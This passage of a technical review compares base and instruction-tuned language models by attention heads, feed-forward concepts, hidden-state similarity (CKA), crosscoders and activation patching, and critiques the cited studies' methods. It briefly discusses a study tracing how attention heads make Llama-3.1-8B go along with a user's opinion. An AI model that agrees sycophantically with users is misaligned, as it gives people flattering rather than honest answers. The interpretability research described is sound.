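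The evidence that the effect *declines* with depth is weaker. In Mistral, the percentage for layers 17 to 24 is almost the same as for layers 1 to 8. Finding a significant result at one depth and a non-significant one at another also does not test whether the effect differs between them. Some of the 45 verbs are close in meaning, so their embeddings probably respond similarly to a weight change, and the 45 verbs amount to fewer than 45 independent observations.

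A more basic problem with reading heads this way is that only the attention heads in layer 1 receive anything close to input embeddings. A head in layer 30 receives hidden states to which 29 layers have already added information, and the direction that represented "write" at the input may represent something else by then. Interpreting heads through word pairs from input embeddings is therefore plausible in the first few layers but unreliable in the last ones. The instruction-verb effect appears in the early layers, where the method works best, so the method could easily miss an effect of the same size in layer 28.

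This also makes the growing change in word pairs hard to interpret. If the pairs in a late head are largely arbitrary, many words will nearly tie for a place on its list, and a small change in the weights can alter which ones make the list without affecting what the head does.

### Reading feed-forward blocks as concepts

Each feed-forward block in LLaMA-7B has 11,008 neurons, each with its own row in the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for the main directions in which the rows vary, using principal component analysis. They subtracted the average row from every row to get $\widetilde{W}$, and solved

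$$\widetilde{W}^\top \widetilde{W}\, v = \lambda v$$

The solution $v$ with the largest $\lambda$ is the direction along which the rows vary most. They took the top 300 of the 4,096 directions in each layer. To interpret each direction, they listed the 15 words whose output embeddings (the vectors the model uses to score the next token) extend furthest along it.

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then labelled the lists. It named the concept that the 15 words have in common, or replied that it couldn't tell. Next it judged whether the concept would be useful for writing, coding, mathematics or translation, and whether it concerned sounds, word structure, syntax or meaning. Wu and colleagues repeated the labelling five times. These are the percentages of concepts suited to each task:

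| Task | Vicuna | LLaMA | p | Mistral-Instruct | Mistral | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 53.5% | 51.5% | 0.015 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 0.195 |
| Coding | 29.5% | 28.6% | 0.035 | 31.9% | 29.7% | 0.00001 |
| Mathematics | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.519 | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.005 |
| Translation | 25.3% | 26.3% | 0.041 | 23.3% | 24.1% | 0.235 |

The percentages of concepts at the four linguistic levels do not change significantly in either family. For example, about 74.7% of concepts concern meaning in both LLaMA and Vicuna. Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning rotates the knowledge in feed-forward blocks toward users' tasks without changing its linguistic structure.

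"Rotates" is a strong word for shifts of one or two percentage points, especially as the paper reports no angles between the directions before and after tuning. Writing concepts show the largest increase in the LLaMA family but no increase in Mistral. The paper attributes this to base Mistral already being good at language modelling, which may be true, but the explanation came after the result. The increase in coding concepts appears in both families and is the best supported of the four.

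The p-values also appear to reflect only variation across the five rounds of labelling, since each model has one set of weights. A low value then means that GPT-3.5 would probably find the same difference if it labelled the same two models again, not that another base model would show the same shift after tuning. Only the coding result for Mistral would pass a strict correction for the 16 tests across tasks, linguistic levels and model families.

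Some of the labels are wrong. For one direction in Vicuna's last layer, the words include "compressor", "destructor", "juror", "tremor", "scissor" and the Indonesian "kantor". GPT-3.5 labelled this direction "occupations/jobs" and classed it as a matter of meaning, though most of the words share an ending, "-or", rather than a meaning. It labelled another list as Indonesian words, though that list contains "vacuum" and "chihuahua". Errors like these would affect both the base and tuned models, so they needn't create a false difference, but they make a real shift of two points hard to detect. GPT-3.5 also labelled so many concepts as useful for writing that Wu and colleagues had to split writing into three narrower tasks.

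A feed-forward block's principal components can change even when the block barely does. The top 300 directions account for only 22.5% of the variance, and the rest is spread over thousands of others. When several directions have nearly equal $\lambda$, a small change in the weights can mix them. This changes the word lists even though the directions still span almost the same space.

The output embeddings that turn directions into words can also change during tuning. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies a related decomposition to the matrix of these embeddings. In Gemma-2-2B, the 30 directions it examines are virtually identical in the base and tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens of several directions change from brackets and punctuation to Turkish, Korean and English words after tuning. In a model like this Qwen, the word list for a feed-forward direction could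 therefore change even if the feed-forward weights did not.

In both LLaMA and Vicuna, concepts about meaning are most common in the middle layers, and concepts about word structure are most common in the first and last layers. Because the two models show the same pattern, the concept percentages give little indication of which layers tuning changes. None of this evidence tests whether following instructions *depends* on the changed directions. Testing that requires interventions such as disabling instruction-specific neurons.

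### Attention with and without an instruction

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared attention in LLaMA with attention in Vicuna and Alpaca, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. The models read five short English articles on science and technology, one sentence at a time.

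For each sentence and layer, they averaged the attention weights of all the heads. This gives one table per layer, in which row $i$ shows how word $i$ distributes its attention over the words up to and including itself. They then compared two tables $A$ and $B$ using

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[ D_{\text{KL}}(A_i \,\Vert\, B_i) + D_{\text{KL}}(B_i \,\Vert\, A_i) \right]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The paper calls $D$ the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula as printed is a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the real Jensen–Shannon divergence it has no upper limit, so a few words with near-zero attention in one model can have a large effect.

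Gao and colleagues set their threshold for a large difference by measuring how much attention diverges between two releases of Vicuna 13B, which share training data but differ slightly in formatting and in how the loss was computed. On plain text, Vicuna 13B is the only one of the four tuned models whose attention differs from its LLaMA base model's by more than this threshold. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters also changes LLaMA's attention by more than the threshold.

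Next they put an instruction before each sentence, either "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:", and compared each model's attention with and without it. In the shallower layers, the instruction substantially changes attention in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. With depth, the effect shrinks in LLaMA but grows in the two tuned models. So tuning mainly extends the base model's existing response to instructions into the later layers.

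Any prefix could change attention, so a control test used one made of random words, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion." With this prefix, Alpaca and Vicuna showed no significantly larger effect than LLaMA in most layers. This rules out the explanation that tuned models are just more sensitive to extra text. The control is less effective at isolating the effect of instructions because, unlike the real prefixes, the random words are ungrammatical and unrelated to the sentence that follows. A prefix such as "She translated this sentence into German:" would be a closer match.

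Gao and colleagues also measured "sensitivity to instructions" in an unusual way. They kept only the attention among the words of the original sentence, discarding any attention from those words to the instruction, and rescaled what remained to add up to 1. The result therefore shows that an instruction changes how the model relates the words of the sentence to each other, but not whether later layers attend more to instruction words such as "translate".

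Two years later, the same group repeated the prefix test in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They again find that instructions change attention more in the tuned models than in LLaMA, but they now report that LLaMA is not sensitive to instructions at either size, which contradicts the earlier paper. Their supplementary tests don't support this new claim. For every model, including LLaMA, the divergence is far above zero with both the instructions and the random words, and the test statistics with instructions are nearly the same for LLaMA 7B (40.8) and Alpaca 7B (41.1). A divergence can't be negative, so a test against zero only confirms that the prefix changed something. Still, these results make the 2023 description of LLaMA, with some sensitivity that fades with depth, more credible than the 2025 one.

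The two papers also differ on whether tuning makes attention rely more on fixed patterns, such as each word attending to the first word, the previous word or itself. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that it does so slightly in the models' deeper layers. In 2025, Gao, Ma and colleagues found no significant difference. Small changes in average attention seem to depend quite a bit on the method of analysis.

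### What attention weights leave out

Averaging over heads can hide large changes. Suppose one head puts 90% of its weight on "river" and 10% on "France", and another does the opposite. If tuning makes the two heads swap roles, the average stays at 50% for each word and the divergence is zero. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads per layer, so if one head moved all its attention from one word to another, the average would shift by only about 3 percentage points. The small change on plain text therefore doesn't rule out large changes in a few heads.

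Even a single head's attention weights show only part of what it does, because they leave out the vectors it carries over from the attended words. A weight of 0.8 on a word whose vector has length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a word whose vector has length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Comparing attention weights would therefore miss any change that tuning made only to these vectors.

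Gao and colleagues acknowledge this debate and mention methods that account for vector length. They chose raw attention weights partly because these already correlate with how people's eyes move back and forth between words when reading. But that correlation is not evidence that the weights explain a model's answers. *Through the Looking Glass*, which discusses eye tracking as a benchmark for language models, warns against taking the analogy between attention and gaze literally, and notes that the match varies across architectures and layers.

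### Why one study points to early layers and the other to late ones

Wu and colleagues find the gain for instruction verbs in layers 1 to 8, while Gao and colleagues find that tuned models differ most from LLaMA in the later layers when the input includes an instruction. Both can be right, because Wu and colleagues derive word pairs from a head's own weights, while Gao and colleagues measure attention on real text, which also depends on what earlier layers have added to the hidden states.

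Suppose tuning changes a head in layer 5 so that it carries more information about the word "translate" to the words of the sentence. Attention in layer 25 may then change because its inputs have changed, even if no weight in layer 25 has. The prefix test would show a difference in layer 25 that was caused by the change in layer 5. It would show much the same difference if tuning had changed the weights of layer 25 directly, so we can't tell from the attention data which happened.

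The methods could also explain part of the contrast. Reading heads through input embeddings works poorly in late layers, so Wu and colleagues could have missed a late change that Gao and colleagues detected. The word pairs as a whole also change most near the output, so not all the word-pair evidence points to early layers.

Putting LLaMA's original weights back into layers 1 to 8 of Vicuna and repeating the prefix test could settle whether the late rise depends on the early changes or has its cause in later layers. Neither group tried this.

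### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have replicated the density, word-pair or concept measurements on models newer than Mistral 7B. The prefix test in the 2025 follow-up to the attention study uses the same LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna models as before. The follow-up includes newer models, such as Gemma-Instruct and Llama 3, only in other tests, such as those measuring how well attention matches eye movements or brain activity.

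The closest parallel to the prefix result comes from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), which compares hidden activations rather than attention. The base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations at matching depths when they process ordinary web text, but their later layers diverge on instructions from IFEval, a benchmark for instruction following. The paper suggests that later layers may perform the functions that tuning targets most, or that the developers may have trained only those layers. Another possibility is that differences accumulate from earlier layers. Whatever the cause, a late difference that appears only with instructions is not limited to the first generation of Llama models.

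*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) follows attention from instruction tokens through several versions of OLMo 1B. At every layer, it links each token to the one or two tokens that token attends to most, then counts how often each head takes part in a path that starts from the instruction. In every version, most heads take part more often than noise would explain. This is some evidence against the idea that only a handful of heads handle instructions, though high attention weights along a path don't prove that the information it carries affects the answer.

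Studies that intervene on attention heads find many similarities between base and tuned models. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that help carry out tasks, which it calls lexical task heads, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base models already have these heads, mostly in the same places and with similar causal effects, but the tuned models have more of them for most tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) uses function vectors, which combine the average outputs of selected heads, and finds that the heads specific to instructions sit several layers earlier after post-training.

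*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures how individual heads affect whether Llama-3.1-8B goes along with a user's opinion on multiple-choice questions. When the phrasing of the questions is matched, the late heads have almost the same effects in the base and tuned models. A regression of one on the other gives a slope of 1.01, and the ten strongest heads have average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. Agreeing with a user is only one behaviour, and not quite instruction following, but the result shows that late heads can keep almost the same role through tuning, even if their weights or attention patterns have changed.

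## Hidden states of base and tuned models, layer by layer

A layer's output depends on the hidden states it receives, so many researchers compare hidden states directly. They save the vector of one token (usually the last) after every layer of the base and tuned models and measure how similar the two vectors are at each layer.

### Two measures of similarity

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of a base vector $y$ and a tuned vector $z$:

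$$\cos(y,z) = \frac{y \cdot z}{\lVert y \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and three inputs gave these vectors:

| Input | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Tuning has rotated every vector by a quarter turn, so the cosine similarity between the base and tuned vectors is 0 for all three inputs. But the vectors still have the same relations to each other. In both models, A and B are at right angles, and C is equally far from both. If the next layer's weights had rotated along with the vectors, the model would behave exactly as before.

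Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations because it compares the relations between inputs. Write the base vectors as the rows of a matrix $Y$ and the tuned vectors as the rows of $Z$, and subtract each model's average vector from its rows. The table $K_Y = YY^\top$ then holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y K_Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y K_Y)\;\mathrm{Tr}(K_Z K_Z)}}$$

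The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y K_Z)$ multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. In the example both models give the same table,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so CKA is $10/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 1$.

Cosine similarity can also be far too high. If every vector has a third entry of 10 in both models, and tuning swaps the vectors of B and C instead of rotating anything, the cosine similarities are 1, 0.975 and 0.975, because the shared entry outweighs the others. CKA subtracts the average vector, which removes the shared entry, and gives 0.7. Hidden states in real models often have a large common component, which may partly explain why Chopra found almost unchanged directions but quite different features after fine-tuning.

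CKA can miss important changes too. It mostly reflects the directions along which hidden states vary most across inputs, so a change in one low-variance direction barely affects it, even if that direction determines whether the model tells the truth or refuses a request. CKA can also be misleadingly high when it is computed on few inputs. If two models produced unrelated random vectors of 4,096 independent numbers, their CKA over 1,000 inputs would still be about 0.8. Real hidden states vary along far fewer directions, which reduces the problem, but a single CKA value means little without a baseline.

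### Models tuned on one task as controls

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on the FLAN collection, which has over 60 datasets in 12 groups, such as translation and sentiment analysis, with ten wordings of the instruction for each dataset. As controls, they tuned over 60 more copies of the same base model, each on a single dataset. For each task and each of the 32 layers, they took the hidden state of the last token of every request and computed the CKA between the task's control and two other models, the base model and the one tuned on all the datasets.

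Comparing layer 12 before and after tuning might show that it changed a lot, but not whether the change had anything to do with translation. The translation control shows how layer 12 changes when a model is trained only on translation. If the base model's layer 12 has a CKA of 0.5 with the control's and the multi-task model's has 0.95 (made-up numbers), multi-task tuning gave the layer roughly the same representations as training on translation alone.

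In the base model, similarity to the controls starts high and generally falls with depth, and it varies more and more between tasks. The multi-task model follows a different course:

- In layers 1 to 9, it is *less* similar to the controls than the base model is, for many tasks.
- In layers 10 to 15, it becomes highly similar to all the controls, to the point that the authors call the representations almost identical.
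- In layers 16 to 32, it stays similar, though somewhat less so.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen divide the layers into three groups, which they call shared, transition and refinement layers. In their account, the shared layers learn general representations that serve many tasks, the transition layers turn these into task-specific representations, and the refinement layers refine those until the model makes its prediction.

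Other measurements also fit a transition around layer 10. In two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, the multi-task model separated the groups of tasks more clearly than the base model from the transition layers onward. In those layers it also needed more principal components than the base model to account for 99% of the variance, while the two models needed about the same number in layers 1 to 9. Harada and colleagues found a similar rise in intrinsic dimensionality in other models, but it started about 0.6 of the way up, whereas layer 10 of 32 is about 0.3 of the way up. Requests with harder vocabulary and longer sentences had a higher CKA with the controls in the multi-task model, and this correlation grew quickly between layers 10 and 15 before levelling off.

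Tuning made the largest changes on tasks where the base model had been least like the controls: translation, summarisation, turning structured data into text, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. For translation and data-to-text, the multi-task model stayed highly similar to the controls from layer 10 to layer 32. Sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, commonsense reasoning and answering factual questions from memory needed much less change. The authors conclude that pretraining had already encoded these tasks well.

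That conclusion holds only if the controls learned their tasks. A barely trained control would be nearly identical to the base model at every layer, and the method would count its task as already encoded. Training stopped once validation loss no longer improved, so some controls may have changed very little. This could be because the base model could already do the task or because the dataset contained little to learn.

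The name "shared layers" also goes beyond the evidence. The multi-task model's early layers differ from those of the 60 single-task controls, but that doesn't establish that they compute something all the controls could use. Training length may explain part of the difference, since longer training gives the early layers more time to change. The multi-task model could train for up to 100,000 steps on 64 examples each, against 10,000 steps on 16 examples each for a control, or up to 40 times as many examples. A control trained for equally long on one task would help separate the two explanations.

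I trust the transition in layers 10 to 15 more, because longer training alone doesn't obviously explain why the multi-task model would become *more* similar to dozens of different controls at once.

It also has limits that the authors acknowledge: all the evidence comes from one 7B model, and they used LoRA rather than full tuning.

They then held out seven tasks from training, including mathematics problems and question classification, and repeated the comparison. Up to about layer 12, the base model was again slightly more similar to the controls for several tasks. In higher layers, the multi-task model became as similar to the controls as the base model, and then more similar. But its similarity varied so much between tasks that they could find no transition layers, and they say their map doesn't generalise to unseen tasks. When a model is given a new kind of request, its layers 10 to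 15 therefore may not do what the map describes.

### Web text and instructions

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* compares Gemma-2-9B with its tuned version and shows the same dependence on inputs more clearly. The two models' later layers diverge on IFEval instructions but not on ordinary web text.

In the paper, Wolfram and Schein compare models by the nearest neighbours of their hidden states, rather than by cosine similarity between models or CKA. For web text, they take 2,048 documents and, at a given layer of each model, find the ten others whose last-token hidden states are closest to each document's. They then report the share of neighbours that the two models have in common, which would be about 0.5% for random lists of ten. This measure ignores rotations, as CKA does, but unlike CKA it covers only close neighbours, so it can miss a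 change that moves whole groups of inputs together.

A layer-by-layer comparison should therefore state which inputs it used. The web-text result alone could suggest that tuning barely changed Gemma's hidden states at any depth, while the IFEval result alone could suggest that it rebuilt the late layers, even though the weights are the same in both tests. Because tuning had little effect on the neighbours of web documents, we can rule out a wholesale rewriting of the late layers that would affect any text.

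Wolfram and Schein also tried strings of 100 random characters, across models from different developers. Early and late layers mostly grouped the strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" had other strings ending in "Uc" as neighbours, but middle layers did not. In any study that uses the last token, part of the similarity may therefore reflect how the inputs end. In the FLAN experiment, each task has ten wordings, and requests with the same wording may well end in the same way. Two models that both grouped requests by wording would get a high CKA even if their representations of the task had little in common.

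### Features that appear after tuning

CKA gives one number per layer and no hint of what changed. Feature dictionaries, such as the sparse autoencoders that Chopra used, try to fill this in by giving each feature its own direction in the hidden state. A crosscoder extends the idea to two models. It has one set of feature activations $f_j$ for both, but a separate direction for each feature in each model:

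$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of a model's hidden state and $b$ is a constant vector. If training shrinks $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero while $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ stays large, feature $j$ seems to exist only in the chat model. Early work interpreted such features as concepts that tuning had introduced.

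In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many "chat-only" features were artefacts. They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The standard method limits the number of active features by adding a penalty of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the loss. If a feature is present in the base model but weak, setting its base direction to zero can minimise the loss. The penalty is also no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature that pointed in exactly the same direction.

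One way to test whether a feature is specific to the chat model is to find the multiple of its chat direction that best reconstructs the base model's hidden states, then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only in the standard crosscoder failed a version of this test. A second crosscoder, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them were in fact specific to the chat model.

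Some of these features are easy to interpret. One responds when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about personal experience and is much more active for "When were you scared?" (57.1) than for "When are people scared?" (15.7).

About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to chat-template tokens, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's turn begins. To test whether this matters, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model with the base model's hidden states at layer 13, except at template tokens, where they kept the chat model's. This brought the output about as close to the normal chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features at every token. So much of the difference at this layer is at a few tokens that ordinary web text never contains, and a comparison without the template would miss it.

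The crosscoder also missed much of the difference between the two models. Adding all its features to the base hidden states closed 78% of the gap between the models' next-token predictions near the start of a response, but 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's hidden state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. The authors acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text.

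Later papers point out that crosscoders can also miss new features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders are biased against features exclusive to one model, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing versions aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Because a standard crosscoder can both label shared concepts as new and miss some that are new, the number of chat-only features it finds is a poor measure of how much tuning changed.

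Counting features in separate dictionaries is no more reliable. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counted features that respond to only one of the tools a model can call. In the 1B version of Gemma 3, the tuned model had more of them than the base model at the same layer. In the 4B version the two counts were nearly equal, and in the 270M version the base model had more. The paper warns that counts from different dictionaries aren't directly comparable and are poor predictors of whether adding a feature will change the model's behaviour.

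### Dictionaries at different depths

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Gemma, so their results don't show which layers have the most new features. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied several layers in *DLM-Scope*, but in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries at six layers of the base Dream-7B, from layer 1 to layer 27, and tested whether base-trained dictionaries still describe the hidden states of the instruction-tuned version. They conclude that the features are stable through post-training. But a dictionary can keep working even if tuning changes when each feature is active, and one model of an unusual kind is weak evidence for a general pattern.

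*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes cited for the claim that instruction following resides in the final layers. The researchers used 800 pairs of inputs to look for features that are on when an instruction is present and off when it is absent. They then added the 15 most consistent features to the hidden state of a prompt that contained no instruction, to test whether the model would still follow the instruction.

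In the tuned Gemma 2 2B, features from the last layer worked best for translation into French. GPT-4o-mini rated 64% of the outputs as following the instruction at least loosely, compared with 33% for features from the layer before. Features from earlier layers mostly led to repetitive, irrelevant text. The last layer also had the cleanest French feature, which most strongly promoted the words "French", "France", "french", "FRENCH" and "Paris".

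A vector added after the last layer feeds almost directly into the word scores, so this feature makes the model more likely to write "French" whether or not it translates anything. One output counted as a success under the looser standard even though it announced a French translation and then continued almost entirely in English. Only about a quarter of outputs met the stricter standard. He et al. also chose 15 features based on tests in the last layer, and earlier layers might need a different number or strength.

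More importantly for locating change, *SAIF* covers only tuned models. A French feature in the last layer may be just as clean in the base model. Without that comparison, *SAIF* shows where a tuned model is easy to push toward an instruction, but not where tuning changed the model.

### Why differences grow toward the output

The most common finding in these comparisons is that the hidden states of the base and tuned models diverge in the late layers, but in many cases we should expect this even if tuning did not change those layers more than the others.

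Let $h_\ell$ be the base model's hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ the function that computes what the layer adds. Let $h'_\ell$ and $f'_\ell$ be the same for the tuned model. The difference $\delta_\ell = h'_\ell - h_\ell$ is then

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + \underbrace{\left[f'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})\right]}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{\left[f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\right]}_{\text{changed input}}$$

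Only the middle term comes from what tuning did to layer $\ell$. The first is carried over from earlier layers, and the last is the base layer's response to the changed input. CKA and cosine similarity do not separate the three.

Suppose tuning makes each of 32 layers add a difference of length 1 to the hidden state. If the differences point in unrelated directions, their sum has length 2 after layer 4, 4 after layer 16 and about 5.7 after layer 32. If they all point the same way, the sum has length 32 after layer 32. In either case, tuning that acted evenly at every depth would appear concentrated in the late layers. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so in measures that divide by their length, the difference may grow more slowly or not at all.

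Differences between models don't always accumulate through the layers. In the FLAN experiment, the multi-task model differs from the controls in layers 1 to 9 but is almost identical to them in layers 10 to 15. Later layers can evidently cancel earlier differences, or add something shared by all the models that is large enough to outweigh them.

Differences in the late layers are also hard to interpret because these layers prepare the model's output. The final hidden state determines the score of every word in the vocabulary, so if two models with the same output matrix predict different next words, their final hidden states must differ. After "Name a river in France.", the base model predicts a line break and another command, while the tuned model predicts "The". The last layers would look very different even if a small signal from layer 3 had caused the change in prediction.

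Studies that use the last token of a request examine the point where the response begins. Minder and colleagues found that substituting base hidden states disturbed the chat model's predictions more than three times as much near the start of a response as over the whole response. On web text, the base and tuned models presumably predict much the same next word, so their late layers would differ little. That alone could produce the pattern in Gemma-2-9B, without any particular change to the late layers' weights. The same effect could explain the drop in CKA that Zhao, Gong and colleagues report near the top of OLMo 2 and Mistral.

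The crosscoder experiment on Gemma 2 2B partly avoids this problem because it feeds the output of the base model's lower half into the tuned model's upper half. This would not affect the final output if tuning had left the first 13 layers unchanged, but it had a considerable effect. Even with the tuned model's hidden states restored at the template tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal tuned model was 0.507 near the start of a response. At least in this model, changes in the lower half affect how a reply begins, though some of the divergence may come from joining two halves that were not trained together.

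## Which attention heads carry an instruction

Comparing hidden states shows where two models differ, but not whether the difference affects the answer. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

### Patching between two prompts

The simplest version uses one model and two prompts that differ in a single word. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, use prompts that list two fields, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", tell the model to return the value of the requested field, and then name the field. If the field is "glyph", the right answer is "sigma". If it is "fruit", the right answer is "orange". The experiment has three steps:

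1. Run the model on the "fruit" prompt and save the hidden state of the requested field's name after every layer.
2. Run it on the "glyph" prompt, but at one chosen layer replace the hidden state of "glyph" with the saved one from the same layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the answer changes from "sigma" to "orange".

This is repeated for every layer and many pairs of prompts. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer switches to the other prompt's answer.

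A patch at the start turns one prompt into the other, so the answer must flip if the model can do the task. A patch at a late layer has no effect if the tokens after "glyph" already encode which field to return. In the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate is high at early layers and falls to near zero at later ones. Pola and Balasubramanian call the layer where it falls the onset of instruction following. Its depth varies between tasks and models.

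The term "onset of instruction following" somewhat overstates what this shows. In two of the three basic tasks, both prompts ask for the same operation (look up a field, or find who wanted to go to a place) and only the item differs. In the third, the prompts ask for either the first or the last letter of a word, so the instruction itself changes. The fall in the flip rate therefore mostly shows when later tokens no longer need to read the item's name.

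This would also explain why harder tasks have about the same onset. Pola and Balasubramanian built two-step versions in which the model must, for example, find a field's value and then return its first letter. The second step adds work after the model has read the field's name, so there is little reason for it to delay the reading. Pola and Balasubramanian instead take the similar onset to mean that the model has already worked out what to do by that layer.

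Their control is weaker than it looks. They also patched tokens from the listed content, which is identical in both prompts, and the answer never flipped. In their example prompts, the content comes before the word that differs. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the patch replaced each vector with an exact copy of itself and could not have changed anything. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses more demanding controls when patching heads: a second prompt with the same rule but different words, and an equal number of randomly chosen heads patched at the same positions.

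In the 8B model, Pola and Balasubramanian also patched the last token before the answer. This had almost no effect before the onset and a larger effect after it, as we'd expect if the information moves toward the end of the prompt. But the flip rate never reached the peak they got by patching the keyword. This is odd because the last token's final hidden state alone determines the next word, so copying it after the last layer should always reproduce the other prompt's answer.

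The study covers only tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning moved the onset. Testing that would require running the same prompts through the base versions.

### Patching a tuned model into its base model

A base model and its tuned version can also read the *same* prompt. The researcher then copies an activation from the tuned model into the base model and measures how much of the gap in some score $m$ this closes:

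$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

A small informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B tested how much single heads contribute to following an instruction. The prompt was an instruction to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", and the score was how much higher the model rated "swift" than "quick" as the next adjective. The tuned model scored 7.37 and the base model scored −1.02, which means the base model was more likely to repeat "quick". Copying the output of one head in layer 30 closed about 20% of the gap. The next best heads closed 4–6% each.

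That head puts 37% of its attention on "quick" in the base model and 85% in the tuned one, and it lowers the score of the word it attends to. So the tuned model seems to suppress copying more strongly. But the weight change responsible may be in an earlier layer, just as it may be for differences in hidden states. This evidence is also limited because it comes from a single sentence about a fox.

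Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched whole layers of Llama 3.2 1B rather than single heads. The data are 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, in each of which people preferred one response ($y^+$) to the other ($y^-$). The score is the margin

$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the instruct model and measured how much the margin grew. Middle layers had the largest effect, while early and late ones had little. Patching in the other direction, from base to tuned, barely changed the margin.

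Chaudhury also tried to predict the effect from how far apart the two models' hidden states were at each of the 16 layers. The regression method, LASSO, shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, and only layer 8 (counting from 0) kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation that layer 8 is the bottleneck, but the negative sign means that a larger difference there went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, and the differences between the models are usually similar at neighbouring layers, so a zero for layer 7 or 9 doesn't show that the layer is irrelevant.

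The size of the effect is hard to interpret too. At layer 9, patching the full hidden states gave an average effect of 160.3, and patching only their four main components gave 161.6. Chaudhury concludes that the change is confined to a few directions. But the share of variance in those components is about 15% in the paper's text and 0.986 in the accompanying table. An effect of 160 also means little without the unpatched tuned model's margin for comparison.

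The weak effect of the late layers could mean that the two models have similar margins on these pairs, because replacing every token's hidden state after the last layer should make the base model's output almost identical to the tuned model's. In that case, the gain from the middle layers can't measure what tuning normally adds. Alternatively, the patch may have covered fewer tokens than the description suggests.

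Chaudhury acknowledges that the results come from one model family and a small part of one dataset, and might differ for other models or prompts. The paper describes the model as tuned with supervised fine-tuning in one place and with DPO in others. Even if the middle layers matter here, the test measures a preference for helpful and harmless responses rather than instruction following.

### From single heads to a function vector

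In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a way to rank all the heads in a model by patching them one at a time. They used prompts with worked examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", from which the model has to infer the task.

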